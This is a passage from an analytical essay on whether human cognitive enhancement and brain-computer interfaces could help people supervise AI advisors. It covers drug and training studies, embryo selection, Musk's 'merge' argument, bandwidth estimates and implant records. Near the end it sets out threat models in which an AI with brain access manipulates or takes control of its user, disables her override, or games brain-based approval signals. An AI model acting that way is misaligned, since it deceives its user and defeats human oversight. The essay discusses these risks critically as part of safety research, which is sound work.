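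Developers have since supplied most of the missing pieces, and the leading AI companies already use agents for much of their coding and research. A small group of researchers can no longer delay such agents much by declining to build them. Someone who reads eight continuations at every step is also much slower than an agent that needs one instruction.

The worry about hidden preferences has held up better. A base model may be a better choice for an advisor without aims of its own, because it hasn't been trained on people's approval. But its user must already know enough to reject its mistakes.

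### Drugs and training

If a small, simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. Enhancement researchers call this Algernon's law. Some improvements may still be possible, since people now have plenty of food and could sustain a brain that uses more energy. But the law is a reason to expect little from a pill, and the evidence so far supports that expectation.

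*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved their test scores by 0.12 standard deviations on average and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no effect. An improvement of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Methylphenidate's largest effects, a little over 0.4, were on recall and sustained attention.

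Better scores on such tests may not lead to better work. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and take an exam on them the next day. Some took methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and some took only a placebo. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. But with about 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, around 0.8 standard deviations.

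The drugs can also make people worse at complicated problems. In *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), people chose items to pack in a knapsack, trying to maximize total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each of the three drugs made them work longer and try more steps, but the items they packed were worth less in total. People who did better than average on a placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. A minister choosing epidemic measures within a budget faces a similar problem, and the drugs might make her choices worse even if she felt more productive.

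Mental exercises mostly make people better at the exercises themselves. A meta-analysis summarised in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) covered 87 studies of working memory training, which exercises the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they practised, 0.3 on other memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on abilities related to intelligence. *Cognitive Training* (2022) pooled 14 meta-analyses of memory training, music, chess and video games, with 21,968 participants. Once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and unpublished failures, people showed no improvement on tasks unlike the ones they had practised.

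This is less discouraging for the minister than for someone who hopes to become generally cleverer. She could take a course in epidemiology and practise finding errors in old plans, which would help her judge plans of that kind. But she would have to start again for a decision about banks.

### Genes

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, dismisses drugs, brain training and language models as far too weak. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he argues that people alive today can't solve, in the time available, the philosophical problems of making advanced AI safe. He wants many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 205, which one person in a trillion would have by chance.

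He considers changing the genes of future children the most promising route. Researchers can add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, and existing scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. If a child's score were 10 standard deviations above average, the expected gain would be

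$$10\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 3.3\ \text{standard deviations}$$

or 50 IQ points.

This extrapolates a relationship found among ordinary people far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Part of the correlation may also reflect the homes children grow up in. If genes accounted for a correlation of only 0.2, the same change would add 30 points, still a large gain.

Companies already screen embryos for disease risk, and parents could use the same method to select for IQ. The gain would be much smaller, because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. Under Benson-Tilsen's assumption of one third, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about five IQ points.

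To reach 50, scientists would have to edit many variants, or select repeatedly among cells or chromosomes. They would then need to give the resulting cell the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Nobody fully understands how to do this, and Benson-Tilsen considers it the main bottleneck.

None of this would help the minister herself. Editing the genes in her brain cells might, but many of those genes had their effect in childhood, and no one has a good way to deliver the edits to enough cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain in intelligence is two or three standard deviations.

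### Brain organoids and consent

Another idea is to add tissue to an adult's brain. Scientists can grow small pieces of brain-like tissue, called brain organoids, from stem cells. There is some evidence that human organoids can connect with the brains of mice, but using them to make a person more intelligent is still speculative.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares adding an organoid, connecting the brain to a computer, and doing both:

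| | Limit on processing | Risk to identity | Limit on authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain alone | Yes | None | Yes |
| With computer | No | None | Yes |
| With organoid | No | Uncontrolled | No |
| With both | No | Controlled | No |

The risk to identity is that the addition changes who the person is. Kitamura assumes that this risk grows with the size of the organoid and that a computer doesn't add to it. Consent is authentic if the decision is the person's own, which Kitamura takes to mean that the person's own brain must do the thinking that makes the consent valid.

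A computer can help with that thinking only by exchanging information with the brain, and the brain can handle only so much. If Φ is the brain's capacity and *g* is how much consent-related thinking a given capacity and exchange of information allow, the most she can do is

$$I\le g(\Phi,\Phi)$$

however powerful the computer is. This applies just as well to an advisor on a screen. A better advisor can give the minister more to agree to, but it can't increase the amount she is able to agree to with understanding.

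An organoid raises the limit because Kitamura counts it as part of her brain. Combining an organoid with a computer then looks best because the computer supplies some of the extra capacity. If she needs 900 extra units, 300 could come from an organoid and 600 from a computer, which would put her identity at less risk than 900 units of organoid.

In Kitamura's scenario, AI improves exponentially, overtaking first the unaided brain and then the brain with a computer, until only people with organoids can compete. But the limit on consent rises only with the organoid, so the decision-maker would need more and more of it to keep up, and the "controlled" risk would grow too. The model also treats new tissue as part of her when determining whether she consented, but as a threat to who she is when assessing risk. If a large organoid replaced her as the decision-maker, its consent would not be hers.

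The model contains no measurements, and Kitamura acknowledges that it leaves out how quickly anyone could develop these technologies.

### Whether enhanced people would arrive in time

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026) points out that an enhanced child born today would take 20 to 25 years to begin working as a researcher. The technology isn't ready either. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong genetic enhancement could be technically possible in 5 to 10 years with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion. Another participant guesses that gains of even 20 to 30 IQ points would take about 50 years, allowing for cautious trials on one generation before the next. By comparison, *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) describes a fund offering $2 million to $4 million this year for all kinds of human enhancement and empowerment.

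Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be confident that AI far beyond human ability is close, and that pausing AI development would leave more time. *Biological superintelligence* suggests using weaker AI to speed up the biology. Commenters on it still expect the stronger AI to arrive first, which seems more likely given how much of a researcher's job AI already does.

Even if enhanced people arrived in time, they might not stay ahead for long. A gain of fifty IQ points would happen once, while AI advisors improve every few months. Enhancement would therefore permanently repair the third premise only if people also limited how capable an advisor could become, though they could set that limit higher than they could without enhancement.

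Another suggestion is to build safe AI first and have it develop the enhancements. That might be quicker, but the minister would have to trust the advisor before she could check it.

### Intelligence without wisdom

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's collection of objections to his own work, compares enhancing intelligence to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength. The child might do little harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but otherwise the result would be disastrous. Enhancement would probably raise what scientists can measure, mostly IQ, so people might become more capable without becoming wiser.

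One commenter noted that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. The commenter took this as evidence that intelligence does little to improve strategic judgement, but these people may also disagree about the danger or prefer the jobs they have.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding. This is plausible for a minister who harms people because she misjudges the effects of her policies. It is much less plausible for a minister who understands the effects and wants them, because greater intelligence, like a good advisor, would help her get what she wants.

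Some people would therefore combine cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement, for example by subsidising the cognitive kind only for people who also accept the moral kind. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as a moral improvement.

### What enhanced people would work on

More intelligent people could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Suppose it is 10 years away and the research needed to make it safe will take 20. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they will take 5 and 10 years, and dangerous AI will still arrive first. For safety research to finish first, enhancement has to speed it up more than twice as much as AI development.

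Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to expect the opposite. AI development offers many experiments that people can run in parallel, so it can use large numbers of fairly clever people. Safety research has fewer useful experiments, often requires one person to understand a long series of earlier results, and pays less.

On the other side, he argues that good outcomes take more ideas to bring about than bad outcomes do. Healing a patient with a knife, for example, takes far more knowledge than cutting one open. If the first very powerful AI could kill everyone, people can't learn from failure and have to work out the answer beforehand, which favours intelligence. Very clever AI researchers might also see the danger and stop.

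He also argues that few people think making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the current level were exactly the safest. One objection he lists offers a possible answer, that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are and might fail to restrain people who are much cleverer. Neither argument settles how enhancement would change the race. That depends heavily on how many people it reaches and what employers pay them to do.

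### A few enhanced people

The first group to get a strong enhancement could use it to gain money, weapons and more enhancements, and so increase its lead. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* gives the example of a totalitarian leader who invests vast resources in making himself more intelligent.

Benson-Tilsen replies that widely available enhancement would also help the majority restrain people who abuse their power. He assumes access will be open, partly because he thinks restricting it would be unworkable and unjust. But he expects the early stages to be expensive, and acknowledges that the first enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them.

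If the minister belonged to that group and her colleagues didn't, they might find her reasoning as hard to check as she once found her advisor's.

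## Connecting the decision-maker to the AI through the brain

If nobody can make the minister much more intelligent, engineers might still connect her more closely to her AI advisor through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three ways BCIs might help make AI safe. They could improve people's own thinking, merge people with AI systems, or supply brain data that helps developers teach an AI what people want.

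Enhancement by BCI would have much the same benefits and limits as enhancement by other means. In Kitamura's model, for instance, a computer attached to the brain can't increase how much a person can agree to with understanding. Supporters of a merge have the more ambitious hope that an AI joined closely enough to a person would no longer be a separate thing whose goals she has to worry about.

### The argument for a merge

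Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. The fullest account of his reasons is Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay for which the blogger Tim Urban interviewed him. Musk's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody knows how to ensure that separate AI systems have goals that are good for people.
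2. If a person and an AI are integrated tightly enough, the AI will be part of her, so it is less likely to turn on her.
3. How tightly they are integrated depends on bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between them each second. Typing with two thumbs is so slow that the AI would just go ahead by itself.
4. If billions of people have an AI extension of this kind, no single person can easily dominate the rest.

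Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that a merge between humans and AI is probably the best case. He reasons that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to have everyone on one team. In his view, a merge could mean putting electrodes in people's brains or just people becoming very close friends with a chatbot. A minister who consults her AI advisor on a screen every day may already have merged with it in the second sense, but that does not make its goals match hers.

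The last step of Musk's argument doesn't need a BCI either. Goldhaber's plan to give everyone a trustworthy advisor would spread power in a similar way, and it shares the weakness that each AI has to be loyal to its own user. The case for an implant therefore depends on the second and third steps.

Urban found the second step hard to grasp. One night he suddenly understood how an AI could be him instead of something he talked to, but the next day he couldn't explain it to a friend. He also asked Musk whether an interface would be enough, since a computer would still think much faster than a person. Musk conceded it wouldn't solve every problem, but thought it was a step in the right direction.

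### Whether an AI could serve the cortex as the cortex serves older brain regions

Musk supports the second step by suggesting that an AI could relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The limbic system is a group of older brain regions involved in hunger, fear and other drives. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does most of the planning and reasoning. Urban points out that hungry people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Similarly, when a merged AI solved a problem, the person would feel that she had solved it herself.

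The comparison does show that a more capable system can serve drives it didn't choose. The cortex can learn to cook or plan a dinner a month ahead, largely to satisfy appetites that the older regions could never plan for. Nobody had to write those appetites down for it. An AI that served people this way would be very close to the goal of the advisor design.

However, the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and a cortex that let its body starve would die too. A company trains an AI system separately from its user, and the system can keep running after she dies or work for someone else. A faster connection wouldn't give the system the same stake in her survival.

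The cortex is also not especially reliable at serving the purposes for which human desires evolved. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people invented contraception, which satisfies the desire without producing children. An AI that served the minister in a similar way might make her feel that her epidemic policy was working when it wasn't.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, calls the comparison "leaky" for a related reason. People worry that an AI will be a competing optimiser that is more intelligent than humans and has different goals. The relationship between the two parts of the brain is not well described that way, so it offers little evidence that connecting an AI to a brain would make the AI safe.

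Even if the AI felt like part of the minister, this could make her less safe. She checks her advisor's recommendations because she knows they come from something other than herself. If the thought "close the schools" simply occurred to her, she would be less likely to ask who had selected the evidence for it. A merge that felt the way Musk hopes could weaken the third premise, that she can tell good advice from harmful advice.

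### Ten bits a second

The third step assumes that people have much more to tell a computer than their fingers can convey. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed measurements made over most of a century and concluded that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

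To measure the rate, researchers work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a key slightly harder or blinking between words doesn't change the text a typist produces, so these differences aren't counted.

A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second, with about five characters in each. Choosing freely among 26 letters would take nearly five bits per letter, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one. The typist's rate is therefore

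$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}}\times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}}\times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}}=10\ \text{bits/s}$$

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Slow fingers could explain this result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and spent slightly longer solving it. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits while studying it, or 11.8 bits a second. If his hands were the main limit, solving the cube should have taken much longer than studying it.

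The figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough guide. Memory champions have managed 4.9 bits a second when memorising binary digits and 17.7 when memorising the order of a pack of cards. Estimates for speech and reading are around 30 to 45. All of these are tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

At 10 bits a second, an hour of decisions comes to 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. A phone photo is often several hundred times as large. Even at 40 bits a second, an hour would come to only 18 kilobytes.

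Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would be fast enough. They think people overestimate how much is going on in their minds because a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which feels like being able to do them all at once.

Typing also accounts for very little of the minister's delay. Choosing one policy out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits. If she thinks for ten minutes and then types her decision in ten seconds, a perfect interface would save only the ten seconds, making her less than 2 per cent faster. A rival who lets a machine decide alone saves the ten minutes as well.

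One reply comes from Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he argues that a device needs to record the brain in detail even if the decisions it detects are simple, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He adds that people want experiences as well as information. Someone who tells a robot to play golf doesn't have as much fun as someone who plays. Both points are good reasons to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, but neither suggests that the minister could make more decisions each second.

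### What a device can read and what a person means

Part of the disagreement is about the word "bandwidth". Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three things it can refer to:

- Interface capacity is how many brain signals a device can record or stimulate, and how precisely.
- Decodable information is what a computer can work out from those signals.
- Confirmed expression is what the person has recognised and authorised as something she means.

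A brain implant can record far more data than its user expresses through it. Suppose an implant has 1,024 electrodes, measures each one 20,000 times a second and stores each measurement in 10 bits. It records about 205 million bits a second. If its user steers a cursor at 11 bits a second, it records more than 18 million times as much as she expresses. Much of this data is noise, and most of the rest is unrelated to where she wants the cursor to go.

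More electrodes can still help by making the computer's estimate of the person's intention more reliable. Jiang expects large gains at first, as devices bypass damaged nerves and get better at predicting the next word. After that, the slowest step is the person deciding what she means.

A device may also decode things she doesn't mean, such as a word that is only one of several she is considering, or a movement she prepares and then cancels. Suppose the minister imagines closing the schools and feels relieved, then remembers her promise to parents and decides against it. A system that acted on the relief would close the schools before she had made up her mind. If it waited for her to confirm, it would be no faster than her own deliberation. Much of the extra speed would therefore come from skipping the deliberation that makes the decision hers, and the first premise requires the decision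 to be hers.

Jiang concedes that this doesn't settle how fast people think. The measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so the brain could contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that never leaves it. How fast such a stream might be is an empirical question. If researchers found one whose contents people could confirm as quickly as they arrived, Musk's point about bandwidth would be much stronger.

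Sending information into the brain has limits too. Jiang doubts that a device could ever install a skill like playing the piano, because the skill depends on the player's hands, hearing and practice as well as her brain. But Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain, which would matter more to a minister.

### What implants could do by late 2026

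Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The first person received the implant in January 2024. By November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental.

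In October 2026 Neuralink announced a new record for controlling a cursor with its implant, 11.32 bits a second, in a post that ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces. The company puts the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The implant's best user is slightly faster than most people are by hand, which is remarkable for someone who is paralysed. The record is also about the rate Zheng and Meister would have predicted, although the cursor test may limit how high anyone can score.

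Implants that produce text are somewhat slower. The last column of this table applies the typist's formula to each rate, without allowing for errors:

| Group | What the user attempts | Words a minute | Approximate bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown University, 2026 | Finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, by January 2026 | Finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford University, 2023 | Speech | 62 | 5.2 |
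| Neuralink, October 2026 | Speech | 75 | 6.3 |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | Speech | 78 | 6.5 |

A person reading aloud at a comfortable pace for an audience manages about 160 words a minute, or 13 bits a second.

Accuracy has improved more than speed. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the Stanford system got 23.8 per cent of words wrong and Neuralink's got 5.8 per cent. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the slower Brown system got 1.6 per cent wrong for the faster of its two users, and that calibrating it took as few as 30 sentences.

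Neuralink's speech result comes from one person's first week, and the company has not said whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak. Everyday use may be a better test. 江流川 (2026) reports in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that a man with ALS, a motor neurone disease, used a speech implant at home for 19 months in a study by the University of California, Davis. He used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced over 180,000 sentences, or about six and a half hours and 310 sentences a day.

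At least one person has also used a brain implant to direct AI. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant in Neuralink's speech study who gave commands to an agent based on the AI model Grok, which can carry out tasks on a computer. Neuralink has published no figures on how reliably this works. It seems more like a new way of speaking to an assistant than a merger with AI, and the assistant is an agent rather than an advisor. As giving orders by thought becomes easier, people may be more tempted to let the AI handle the rest.

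Altman has co-founded a rival company, Merge Labs. *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) reports its June 2026 valuation as $850 million, compared with $9 billion for Neuralink. These valuations reflect investors' hopes more than what either company can do.

Devices that send signals into the brain are cruder. Jiang cites implants that let people feel what a robotic arm is touching, which helps them control it, and others that stimulate the brain to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. In January 2026 Musk announced Blindsight, an implant meant to restore vision, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. These devices deliver sensations or alter the brain's rhythms, but none of them can convey an argument about schools to a minister, who can already get one by reading.

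*The Merge*, Vance's 2026 profile of Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, describes a device that reads signals from his motor cortex and sends them to a computer. Although Vance also describes AI as fused into Arbaugh's brain, the two-way connection in Musk's argument is still a long way off.

### Whether a merge is more than faster interaction

niplav looked for a clear explanation of how a merge would make AI safe and couldn't find one. Most proposals seemed to amount to people and computers exchanging information faster. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, study its workings or refuse its advice. If none of this makes the AI safe, doing it faster probably won't either.

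A fixed speed-up also loses its value as AI improves. If a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears once the AI is twice as capable. More generally, if the AI's ability doubles every *T* months, a one-off improvement by a factor of *k* lasts for

$$T\log_2 k\ \text{months}$$

AI systems' efficiency at designing experiments has recently doubled every three months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in about ten months, enough to offset a tenfold improvement in supervision.

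Ten months could still be valuable if safety researchers used them well, and niplav accepts that a large enough increase in speed can change what is possible. But as with other enhancements, AI developers could use the same implants, so the implants might not speed up safety research relative to AI development.

niplav does consider merges that would change more than the speed. For example, developers could build an AI that plans only a few steps ahead and leave the long-term planning to a person with a BCI. This resembles the advisor design, with the person inside the machine instead of in front of it, and it would make her the bottleneck again. Or she could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and stop it when something looked wrong. But if people take in at most about 45 bits a second when they read, she would have to rely on a summary, and somebody or something would have to choose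 what went into it.

Bostrom had raised similar doubts in *Superintelligence*, before Neuralink existed. Brain surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen and a keyboard. The eye already delivers information faster than the brain can make sense of it, so a faster input would help little unless the brain also got better at understanding it. Different brains also don't store ideas in a common format that a machine could simply read or copy.

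niplav points out that Bostrom was asking whether BCIs could produce superintelligence, which is a different question from whether they would make it safe. A merge could fail to make people as capable as the best AI and still help them supervise a weaker one. Musk, however, wants people to keep up with the best AI, and Bostrom's doubts apply directly to that.

### Connecting to an AI with bad aims

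A BCI could make an AI with aims of its own more dangerous. An advisor on a screen has to persuade the minister with words, and people have a lot of experience with attempts to persuade them. niplav argues that the brain has no comparable defence against signals sent directly to its neurons. An AI with this access might be able to take control of the minister and use her to act in the world, while everyone else believed that a human was still making the decisions.

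Limiting the device to a few signals in one region would reduce the risk but make the device less useful, and niplav doubts that the limit would be enough, because the brain isn't divided into neatly separate parts. A device that could only read brain signals would be safer, because the AI could then influence her only through what she saw and heard, as an ordinary advisor does.

But even a read-only device would help an advisor that was trying to mislead her. Suppose its goal is to get her to close the schools, and it could describe the danger to children in three ways. Without a BCI, it would have to guess which would work, and would find out only when she decided. With a BCI, it could mention each briefly, see which made her most anxious, and build its briefing around that. The device would also record the doubts she kept to herself, so the advisor could answer them before she consulted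 anyone else.

niplav's other objection is that an AI with different goals has a reason to remove her influence. Whatever it wants, it can achieve more of it if she can't interfere. A BCI that let her override its plans would be an obstacle, and it might try to disable the device or learn to produce plans that she wouldn't want to override.

A supporter of the merge could reply that the AI would have no such reason if it were really part of her. But this assumes that the AI already shares her goals, which is what the merge was supposed to achieve. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or doesn't pursue a goal as far as it can. An advisor without aims of its own would meet the second condition, but the minister could also use it safely through a screen.

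Collecting these arguments raised niplav's estimate of the expected value of brain-computer interface research by a factor of perhaps 1.5. But niplav still thinks other research is more promising, such as understanding what happens inside neural networks.

### Learning values from brain data

In Long's third role, developers would record people's brain activity while they judged an AI's answers, and use the recordings as extra training data. This wouldn't require anyone to merge with an AI. The device would only need to read brain signals, and the minister wouldn't need one if volunteers took part in her place.

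Brain data is appealing because ordinary feedback contains very little information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and a rating from 1 to 10 carries about 3.3. A commenter on Long's proposal suggested that brain data might reveal many reactions at once, such as how funny, disgusting or embarrassing someone finds an answer. Fifteen independent ratings from 1 to 10 would carry about 50 bits. Few people could report that many reactions separately, even if their brains registered them.

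Long describes several ways to use such data. Developers could train a system to imitate people's brain activity as well as their words, in the hope that it would think more like a person. They could let the judge of a debate express more than which side won. Or they could use the data to narrow down what someone might value.

The last of these could help an advisor tell a person's goals from her biases, which it can't always do from her behaviour alone. If the minister rejects a plan, she may dislike it or may have misunderstood it. A recording that showed signs of confusion would suggest that she had misunderstood, and the advisor could explain the plan again instead of concluding that she didn't want it.

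But to find out which signals in a recording mean disgust, researchers have to show people things and ask how they feel, so the data would depend partly on the same reports it was meant to improve on. Some of the relevant regions are deep in the brain, where devices outside the skull have trouble reading them and implants in the motor cortex don't reach. It is also unclear whether any single part of the brain represents what a person values. Long thinks existing devices might be good enough for some uses, but doesn't know how much detail each use would need.

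Cheaper sources, such as facial expressions, heart rate and pupil size, might supply some of the same information. The AI safety researchers Long spoke to didn't know of anyone using even those. Part of the reason was that there was still so much to learn from language alone.

Jiang's distinction matters here too, because a reaction isn't the same as a value. A minister may feel sick at the thought of turning an ice rink into a mortuary and still believe, on reflection, that the city needs the mortuary. An AI that treated her disgust as her real opinion would overrule her judgement in the name of her values. And if developers rewarded an AI for producing signs of approval in people's brains, it could learn to produce those signs without doing anything that deserved approval, much as a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to flatter.
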